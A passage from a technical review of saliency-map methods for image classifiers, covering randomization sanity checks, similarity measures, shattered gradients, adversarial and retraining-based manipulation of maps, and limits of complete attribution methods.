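The weight test starts with a map from the trained model. The tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, makes a new map for the same image and class, and compares it with the original. The tester then randomizes the next layer down as well and repeats the comparison, continuing until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

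Their main model was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomized block by block in 17 stages. They repeated the test on small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. One network, with two convolutional layers, classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. Another, with only fully connected layers, reached 98.7%. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off. Drawing them from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

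Since two maps can look alike even when their scores differ, Adebayo and colleagues also measured similarity. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each map's pixels by score and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. For ImageNet, they added two measures designed for natural images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. The other measure summarises the edge directions in each 16 × 16 pixel cell as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), then correlates the summaries of the two maps. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

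### Training on scrambled labels

The label test trains a network on labels that are unrelated to the images. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images, which a large enough network can do by memorising them. Each network's accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues then compared its maps for test images with those from a network of the same architecture trained on the true labels.

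Chen and colleagues gave their agent a similar question, asking it to decide whether a dog classifier had learned from wrong labels. If a method produced identical maps for networks trained on correct and wrong labels, no agent could answer from the maps alone. But an agent might be able to answer from small numerical differences that a person can't see.

### What changed and what didn't

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed clearly when the weights or labels did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the higher layers lost their trained weights. The maps still looked like reasonable explanations of the class. Adebayo and colleagues revised the paper in 2020 because of a bug in the guided backpropagation experiments, and reported that the results and conclusions stayed the same.

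Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were harder to judge because their maps still looked like the image after randomization, although the signs of the scores were scrambled. Multiplying by the input explains both effects. Suppose an image has two background pixels with value 0 and two pixels in a digit's stroke with values 200 and 250. If the gradients at the stroke pixels are 0.1 and −0.2, the products are 0, 0, 20 and −50. If randomization changes those gradients to −0.3 and 0.1, the products become 0, 0, −60 and 25. Both signs flip, but a heat map of absolute values shows a bright stroke on a black background in both cases. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect without a network by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers.

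So whether these methods pass depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a note by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who found that the method passes the cascading test when the signs are kept. Someone who looks only at the map's brightness still can't tell a trained model from an untrained one, but an agent that receives the signed numbers could in principle do so.

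### Why untrained networks draw edges

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. An edge detector would outline a bird in a photo, so seeing the same outline in the saliency map for "bird" doesn't show that the network used the bird's shape, though a viewer may take it as evidence of that.

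They traced the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w. The network applies the filter everywhere in the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. The gradient at a pixel is then:

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

Here a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on the filter's weights and which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient changes.

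A single row of pixels can illustrate this. Suppose the left half of the row has the value 10, the right half has the value 50, and the filter has the arbitrary weights 2, 1 and −2. The filter's output is 10 in the left half and 50 in the right half, so the ReLUs are on in both, except at the two positions next to the boundary, where the outputs are −70 and −30 and the ReLUs are off. The gradient is 1 everywhere in the flat areas and −1, −2, 2 and 3 at the four pixels around the boundary. A heat map of these values would show an edge even though the filter is untrained.

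Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same principle holds in deep networks. It can't be the full explanation, because the plain gradient of a deep network changed in their tests. When the upper layers are random, each ReLU near the bottom receives a signal of random size and sign from above, which tends to obscure the edges with noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals, which makes a large difference.

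### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights. The idea behind the proof fits in a patch of two pixels, with values 3 and 4. Take two filters that respond to it equally strongly:

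- The filter (2, 1) gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10.
- The filter (0.4, 2.2) gives 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10.

These filters are mirror images about the direction of the patch, and a random network is equally likely to contain either. In the backward pass, each active filter adds its own weights to the map, multiplied by the signal it receives from the layer above. If both signals are 1, as they could be in guided backpropagation, the result is (2.4, 3.2), which is the original patch at 80% of its brightness. If the signals are 1 and −1, which only ordinary backpropagation allows, the result is (1.6, −1.2), which doesn't resemble the patch.

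With many random filters, the parts that resemble the patch add up and the rest cancel out. This produces a sharp picture of whatever the filters respond to, and the picture depends little on the class or the upper layers. That would explain why the X-ray maps remained after all the trained weights were lost. The sharpness people like in these maps is therefore not evidence about the model.

### Does the choice of task decide the result?

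A map may look the same after randomization even if the method depends entirely on the model. In MNIST, for example, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A perfect explanation of a trained network would highlight the digit, and a map from an untrained network would highlight it too, because it would pick out the digit's edges.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove this problem by designing their own tasks. Their images contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and compared both with a random network of the same architecture. A good map should highlight the object its network was trained to name. The maps did this, and they looked different from the random network's maps. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so Yona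 and Greenfeld saw no reason in the tests to prefer either method.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on training. A network trained to ignore shapes may stop responding to them in its lower layers, and an image rebuilt from those responses would then leave the shapes out. But the result comes from artificial images in which the irrelevant object is easy to separate. It doesn't overturn the X-ray example, where a user with a real medical model couldn't have told from the map whether the model had been trained. A method that fails on one task may therefore pass on another, and testers should choose images where the trained and untrained maps ought to differ.

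### Noise can get the best score

Binder and colleagues also questioned the use of the similarity scores to rank methods. They compared the weight test with a test of faithfulness on three ImageNet networks, averaging over 1,000 images. In the faithfulness test, they replaced the 30 image regions that a map scored highest with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the model's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. In the weight test, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three.

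Part of the reason lies in SSIM. For each patch of two maps A and B, it includes the factor:

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0, and with variances of 0.05 and a C₂ of 0.0009, a usual value for scores between 0 and 1, the factor is about 0.009. Low similarity counts as a good result, so a method that ignored the model and drew random dots would rank near the top. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which lowers their similarity scores whether or not they carry information about the model.

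This seems to me a decisive objection to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

Guided backpropagation still fails the test, because noise can explain a low similarity but not a high one. The faithfulness test doesn't settle which method is better either. Blurring the strongest shapes in a photograph damages the evidence for most classes, so a map of those shapes could score well without depending much on the model. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are also imperfect because they feed the model partly implausible images.

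### How much should a map change?

The cascading test also leaves part of the model intact at every stage but the last. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomized model as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers that keep their weights and g is the randomized layers above. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever g is. A faithful map must give the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, so both maps should be dark wherever φ doesn't respond.

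Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12. The LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still gave little weight to grass and the surface of a lake. Bright areas also tend to survive, because strong activations usually outweigh weak ones whatever the random weights above them. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, but activations in one are at least ten times those in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution to a unit above is positive, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

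Randomizing a layer has even less effect in some architectures. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add that input to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP map hardly changed. This was the correct result, because most of the signal had bypassed the randomized layer.

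Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to compare two methods that both pass. Their argument about φ is also weaker when every layer is random, so complete randomization is the clearest version of the test.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. The other replaces the similarity measure with a test that randomizes the whole model at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, assuming that a model without structure should give a less orderly explanation. A method that always drew random dots would show no increase, so it would no longer score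 well. The assumption would need checking for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid keeps any map fairly simple.

### The tests in 2026

Researchers still find failures when they run the weight test on new methods. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two networks with no negative weights, whose outputs differ by exactly the original output. They applied existing saliency methods to the split version. When they randomized the last three layers of VGG16, the maps from SplitLRP, their version of LRP, hardly changed. The rank correlation with the original maps was between 0.999 and 1.000, and the HOG similarity was at least 0.994. For gradient × input, the figures were 0.082 and 0.313.

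By SSIM, however, SplitLRP had changed more than gradient × input, with similarities between 0.446 and 0.562 compared with 0.621. Someone who reported only SSIM could have presented the least sensitive method as more sensitive than gradient × input. Zimmermann and Loho also write that their other methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, had substantially lower similarities than all the baselines. Their figures support this for most SSIM comparisons, but both methods had HOG similarities above 0.67, well above those of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

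They blame SplitLRP's insensitivity on gradients that grow out of control when no weight is negative. A simpler explanation may be that repeatedly mixing relevance in non-negative proportions tends to even it out, wherever it started. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. After three layers, the split is 52% to 48% if all the relevance started on the left, and 48% to 52% if it all started on the right. The starting point, which depends on the class and the top layers, then has almost no effect. This fits the finding that SplitLRP maps were most stable when computed for early layers, since the relevance had passed through more layers to get there.

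A low similarity can also depend on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) tested a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own map by scoring each of 196 patches for the class. Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. After complete randomization, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original ones, which looks like a clear failure. But the overlap between the top 10% of patches was only 0.109, about what chance would give.

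Both figures can be right because the maps are smooth and have no negative values. Take one map with scores of 5, 6, 5 and 4 and another with 5, 4, 5 and 6. Their cosine similarity is 98/102, or 0.96, although the highest patch on one map is the lowest on the other. The large common level of about 5 hides the differences, which are the only part of the map that tells patches apart. Angelakis ran the same check on five other methods, using 28 images in total:

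| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in patch map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Angelakis concludes that Integrated Gradients was the most sensitive to the weights on every measure. The overlap column contradicts this, because four other methods kept fewer of their top patches than Integrated Gradients did. RISE has the second-highest cosine similarity and the lowest overlap, probably because its scores are all close to the model's average output. With only 28 images, small differences in the table mean little, but the disagreement between the columns is large.

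### What a pass is worth

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the tests in 2018, described them as potentially useful initial checks and not an ultimate measure of quality. Later papers, such as *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, have sometimes treated a pass as showing more than that.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized the weights of its patch-based model, HiT, layer by layer and found that the new maps had little similarity to the originals. The paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A program that used the weights to seed a random pattern would also pass this test, even though its maps would be worthless as explanations.

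In practice, maps can also depend more on the learned weights without agreeing better with the relevant part of the image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared maps made with five methods for 11 models, using chest X-rays and pet photographs where annotators had marked the relevant regions. Pretraining generally made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently concentrate the scores in the marked regions. Some of those maps may have been faithful to models that relied on something outside the regions, and the randomization tests can't distinguish such maps from bad ones.

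A map must therefore pass the randomization test to explain what a model learned, but passing is not enough. If a map stays the same after the model's weights are completely randomized, on images where it ought to change, it can at most reflect the image and the network's architecture. Neither a person nor an agent can use such a map to find out what the model learned, including whether it learned from wrong labels.

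## Why gradient-based maps can be unstable or misleading

A saliency map can depend on what the model has learned and still mislead. Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests, but in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained classifiers so that Grad-CAM highlighted the border of a photograph regardless of where the object was. The classifiers lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Other failures occur without tampering, because they come from the functions deep networks compute or from how a method defines its scores.

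### Shattered gradients

A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions. Within each region the same units are on, so the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and its gradient doesn't change. At the border between regions, the gradient jumps. A deep network can have an enormous number of regions, so two nearly identical photographs may fall in different ones and get different saliency maps.

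A network with one input shows how quickly depth makes this worse. Take a layer that computes:

t(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

Suppose a layer's output rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. Ten such layers in sequence produce an output that stays between 0 and 1 but has 1,024 straight pieces. The gradient on each piece is either 1,024 or −1,024, and its sign flips each time x changes by about 0.001. Two inputs at equal distances on either side of a peak have the same output but opposite gradients.

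The same process occurs in trained classifiers, but in a much less extreme form. It is called shattering, after *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), which compares gradients at neighbouring inputs. In an ordinary network with 50 layers, the gradients were indistinguishable from white noise, where each value is unrelated to the next. ResNets of the same depth kept some correlation between neighbours. In ResNets with batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, the correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√L for L layers, so a network four times as deep keeps half as much. The paper studies why deep networks are hard to train, so its figures don't measure how noisy a trained classifier's map will be, but they make it plausible that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from shattering.

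The natural remedy is to average gradients over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. In the ten-layer example, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.01 would average signed gradients from many pieces, and the result would be almost exactly 0. That correctly describes the broad trend, which is flat, but not the network's response at the original input.

Another option is to avoid gradients. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, write that perturbation methods such as occlusion, LIME and RISE overcome shattering but need more computation. Their maps can still be unstable. In the experiments in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), adding slight random noise to handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's probability for the predicted class, but it changed the LIME and occlusion maps, in some cases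 dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive, apparently because it scores whole regions and gives many of them no score.

### Small changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) measured how small changes to an image affect its saliency map. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that measures activations against a baseline.

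The figure makes the maps seem less stable than they are. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels by chance, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The maps are much less reliable for ranking individual pixels than for marking a general area.

Deliberate changes distorted the maps more. Ghorbani and colleagues altered each image in 300 small steps, each chosen to change the map as much as possible, and kept only results with the same predicted class. They also limited how much any pixel value could change, for example to 8. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack but still vulnerable.

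Their explanation starts from a model with one layer, S = g(w·x), where g is a curved function. Its gradient is g′(w·x) × w. If the image changes by δ, the gradient changes, relative to its size, by approximately:

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

An attacker can make w·δ large by changing every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that the small effects add up. Suppose a colour image has 150,528 values, and their weights are equal in size, with squares that add up to 1. Each weight then has a size of about 1/388, and w·δ is 388 × ε, so changing each value by 0.01 moves w·x by almost 4. With more pixels, a smaller change to each one is enough to move w·x by the same amount.

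In this simple model, the same change also changes the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that in deeper networks, the direction that changes the map most can be perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction most. An attacker can then alter the map while barely changing the prediction.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the map should look like. Starting from an image x, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimised:

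‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ × ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the saliency map, hᵗ is the target map, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The experiment used VGG-16 and 100 randomly chosen images for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The target was the map of another image, so a photograph of a dog could be given the map of a cat. The altered images looked very similar to the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

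Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. All the images that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth version rounds the kinks off:

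softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes the softplus function almost a ReLU, and a small β makes it smoother. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient's direction can turn by at most β × C × d, where d is the distance travelled along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. Lowering β therefore limits how much anyone can manipulate the map.

The remedy is to keep the trained weights but replace ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, only when computing the map. In experiments, this recovered the original maps from manipulated images. Even when attackers knew about the smoothing, the smoothed methods resisted manipulation much better than the unsmoothed ones. For a one-layer network, softplus gives the same result as SmoothGrad averaged over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, but takes only one forward and one backward pass. The drawback is that the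 softened network isn't the one that made the prediction. For an input of −1, a ReLU passes nothing back, while a softplus with β = 1 passes back 27% of the gradient. Anyone who uses such a map should at least check that the softened network predicts the same class as the original.

Ghorbani and colleagues don't think these attacks show that the plain gradient is broken. It correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and the network really is sensitive to different pixels in each. This is a fair defence of the gradient as a measurement, but it doesn't help a doctor who reads the map as showing where the evidence for a tumour is, because that reading should hold for any scan that looks the same.

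### Retraining a model to change its maps

Whoever supplies a model can change its maps for every image at once. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on ImageNet with a loss of two parts:

classification loss + λ × map penalty

One penalty pushed high scores to the border of the image, another lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, and a third moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. In a more deceptive version, Heo and colleagues combined photographs of African elephants and fire trucks into single images and trained the network so that its map for the elephant marked the truck, and vice versa.

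The changes carried over to the whole validation set and to other saliency methods. For example, a network trained to distort its LRP maps also had distorted Grad-CAM and gradient maps. The networks lost about 1 point of top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones, in addition to the 2 points of ordinary accuracy.

Heo and colleagues also give an example of why someone might do this. They trained a classifier to predict people's incomes, and its LRP map showed high importance for race and sex. After they fine-tuned the classifier, the map showed no importance for either, but accuracy was essentially unchanged. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the fine-tuned classifier still relied on race and sex, since it could have switched to other columns that carry similar information. That doubt is weaker for the ImageNet networks, because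 the frame of a photograph can hardly contain enough information to identify which of 1,000 classes the photograph belongs to.

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered a network's weights and architecture so that Grad-CAM produced any map they wanted, with almost no effect on accuracy. They also built a version whose maps were normal unless the image contained a particular pattern, so checking a few maps may not expose the tampering. A saliency map is therefore weak evidence about a model whose supplier has a reason to hide how it works.

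### Shifting the input

Some maps depend on how a program stores the image, even when the model's behaviour doesn't. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every image and cancelled it in the first layer of the network. A first-layer unit computes w·x + b, where b is a fixed number called the bias. If the bias changes to b − w·m, the unit's value stays the same:

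w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Everything after the first layer is then identical, and so is every prediction.

Suppose the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ receives an image with one white pixel followed by one black pixel. If white is stored as 1 and black as 0, the image is (1, 0) and the output is 2. Storing white as 0 and black as −1 shifts both pixels by −1, so the same image becomes (0, −1). With a bias of 3 to offset the shift, the output is still 2 × 0 − 1 + 3 = 2.

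| Method | Black = 0, white = 1 | Black = −1, white = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST with a three-layer network that was 98.3% accurate under both encodings. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same maps for both encodings. Gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave different ones.

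They then used a picture as the shift, adding a faint cat, computed from a hand-drawn one, to every digit image and adjusting the network's biases to cancel it. The cat had no effect on any prediction, but it appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline. SmoothGrad can't fix this, because it averages maps that all contain the same cat.

The Integrated Gradients maps are not exactly wrong, given their baselines. In the second encoding, zero means white, so the zero baseline is a white image, and the black pixel does lower the output by 1 relative to white. The cat appears because every image contains it and the plain black baseline doesn't. Shifting the baseline by the same amount as the images restores the original map, because the differences between image and baseline and the gradients along the path stay the same. Gradient × input has no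 baseline to adjust, so its maps are comparable only between models that encode images in the same way, which matters for an agent that receives maps from many base models.

### Adding the same function to every class score

The softmax leaves a gap between a model's class scores and its predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every class score fⱼ(x). Two lines show the effect on the probability of class c and on the gradient of its score:

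e^(f_c + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^g × e^(f_c) / (e^g × Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)) = p_c

∇(f_c + g) = ∇f_c + ∇g

The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of the score changes by ∇g. Since g can be any function with a gradient, the new map can show almost anything.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19. Their g was 10 times the sum of the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM computed from the class scores then highlighted the top-left corner for both the soccer ball and maze classes. Adding g didn't change the maps computed from the probabilities. Further training wouldn't remove the added connection, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it has no gradient with respect to g.

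The common practice of computing saliency maps from raw class scores can be misleading. A class's raw score can rise by the same amount as all the others, which has no effect on the prediction. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores because a class's probability can rise when only another class's score falls.

The gradient of a probability avoids the second problem:

∇p_c = p_c × (∇f_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ)

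Adding ∇g to every score gradient adds it to both terms in the brackets, so it cancels. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3, and the gradients of these scores at one pixel are 0.4 and −0.1. The probability of "cat" is 0.88, and its gradient at that pixel is 0.88 × 0.12 × 0.5, or about 0.05. If ∇g is 2 at that pixel, the score gradients become 2.4 and 1.9, but the probability's gradient is still about 0.05.

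Using probabilities brings back the saturation problem, however. If the cat score were 15, the same pixel would have a probability gradient of only 0.000003. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same point about the gradient of the training loss, which is so small for confident predictions that any noise can outweigh it. The gradient of the difference between the two scores would avoid both problems, because g cancels and the result is 0.5 in either case. But the user then has to choose which class to compare with, and the map applies only to that comparison.

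Similar models can still have different gradients even when g cancels exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid wave, ε × sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient can change by as much as 10. Using probability gradients also doesn't prevent shattering or manipulation of the image.

Although score gradients can be anything, those of ordinary networks often resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the scores also encode how typical an image is of each class. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, with an extra loss term that strengthened this property. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, but the gradient maps became clearer. The new network's gradients were also better than the ordinary network's own at finding pixels that the ordinary network could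 do without. A map can therefore do well in a pixel-removal test by marking what is typical of a class, even if it came from a different model.

### What complete and linear methods can't guarantee

Completeness requires a map's scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this property can be an obstacle to answering some simple questions about a model, such as whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise or lower the class score.

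A model with one input shows why. The score of that input must equal f(x) − f(x′), so it contains no information about the slope at x. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- The first is f(x) = x, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = ½ and then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at x = 1.

The input gets a score of 1 in both models, but a slight increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The input can also get different scores in two models that behave identically near x = 1. For example, it gets a score of −2 in a third model whose output starts at 3 but matches the second's from x = ½ onwards.

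The theorem extends this to many inputs under three further conditions:

- The method is linear, which here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the question is about.
- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ReLU networks do.

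Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues consider any rule that uses a method's scores to decide between two kinds of model behaviour near the image, such as rising and falling output. For each kind, they take the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models that behave that way. If the method is complete and linear, these two chances add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin flip.

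The theorem shows that Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores are not guaranteed to reveal how a model responds to nearby changes. Both methods do satisfy completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem also concerns the worst case over a wide class of models, so an agent that meets only a narrow family of base models could still learn something useful from such maps.

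Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. They trained ten networks on each of three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), then used the maps to predict which way the output would move when a pixel changed and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance on both tasks, but so were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On some tabular datasets, where the networks were simpler, the last three did much better than chance. The image tasks were also very demanding because they involved single pixels, while people usually look at regions of a saliency map.

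The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the plain gradient isn't complete. For a sufficiently small change to a pixel, it correctly distinguishes models that respond from models that barely do. How small the change must be depends on the model, and in a network with shattered gradients it may be smaller than any change of practical interest. SmoothGrad, LIME and occlusion aren't complete either, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't guarantee they are right.

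As an alternative to saliency maps, Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly by changing the input many times and looking at the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing one pixel by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials give at least a 92% chance of finding such an effect if one exists. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels changed together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels, which makes the method slow.

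### Training models to have stable maps

Averaging and softplus smooth the map after training, while adversarial training changes how the model is trained. At each step, it searches for the small change to a training image that increases the loss most, and trains the model on the altered image. This should also make the gradients more stable, since a model whose output changes little near an image is less likely to have steep slopes there.

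Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. After the network's first block, they blurred each feature map, combined the blurred maps using learned weights and added the result to the originals. They compared three versions of each network on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

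Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when the image contained noise, and smoothing made them more stable still. The results were less favourable on relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores. Lower values are better:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
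|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The stability figures are for plain gradient maps. Bhusal and colleagues write that smoothing restores the stability lost in adversarial training, but in every row the smoothed network is still less stable than the ordinary one, and on CIFAR-10 the recovery is negligible. Part of the loss of stability may come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes the scores steadier, so the result can be larger even if the map changes no more than before. The loss of accuracy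 is clearer, at almost 30 percentage points on ImageNette.

Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps from the three versions to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the students didn't know which model had produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. On information, the maps averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. On trust, they averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed version as the easiest to understand.

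These ratings don't measure whether the maps were correct or whether they helped the students predict what the model would do. The students gave the lowest average trust rating to maps from ordinary training, which had produced the most accurate model on both datasets. A noisy map may accurately show a network's noisy gradients, and guided backpropagation shows that a clear map can contain very little information about the model. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn that some researchers choose a method's settings to make the result easier for people to interpret and ignore faithfulness.

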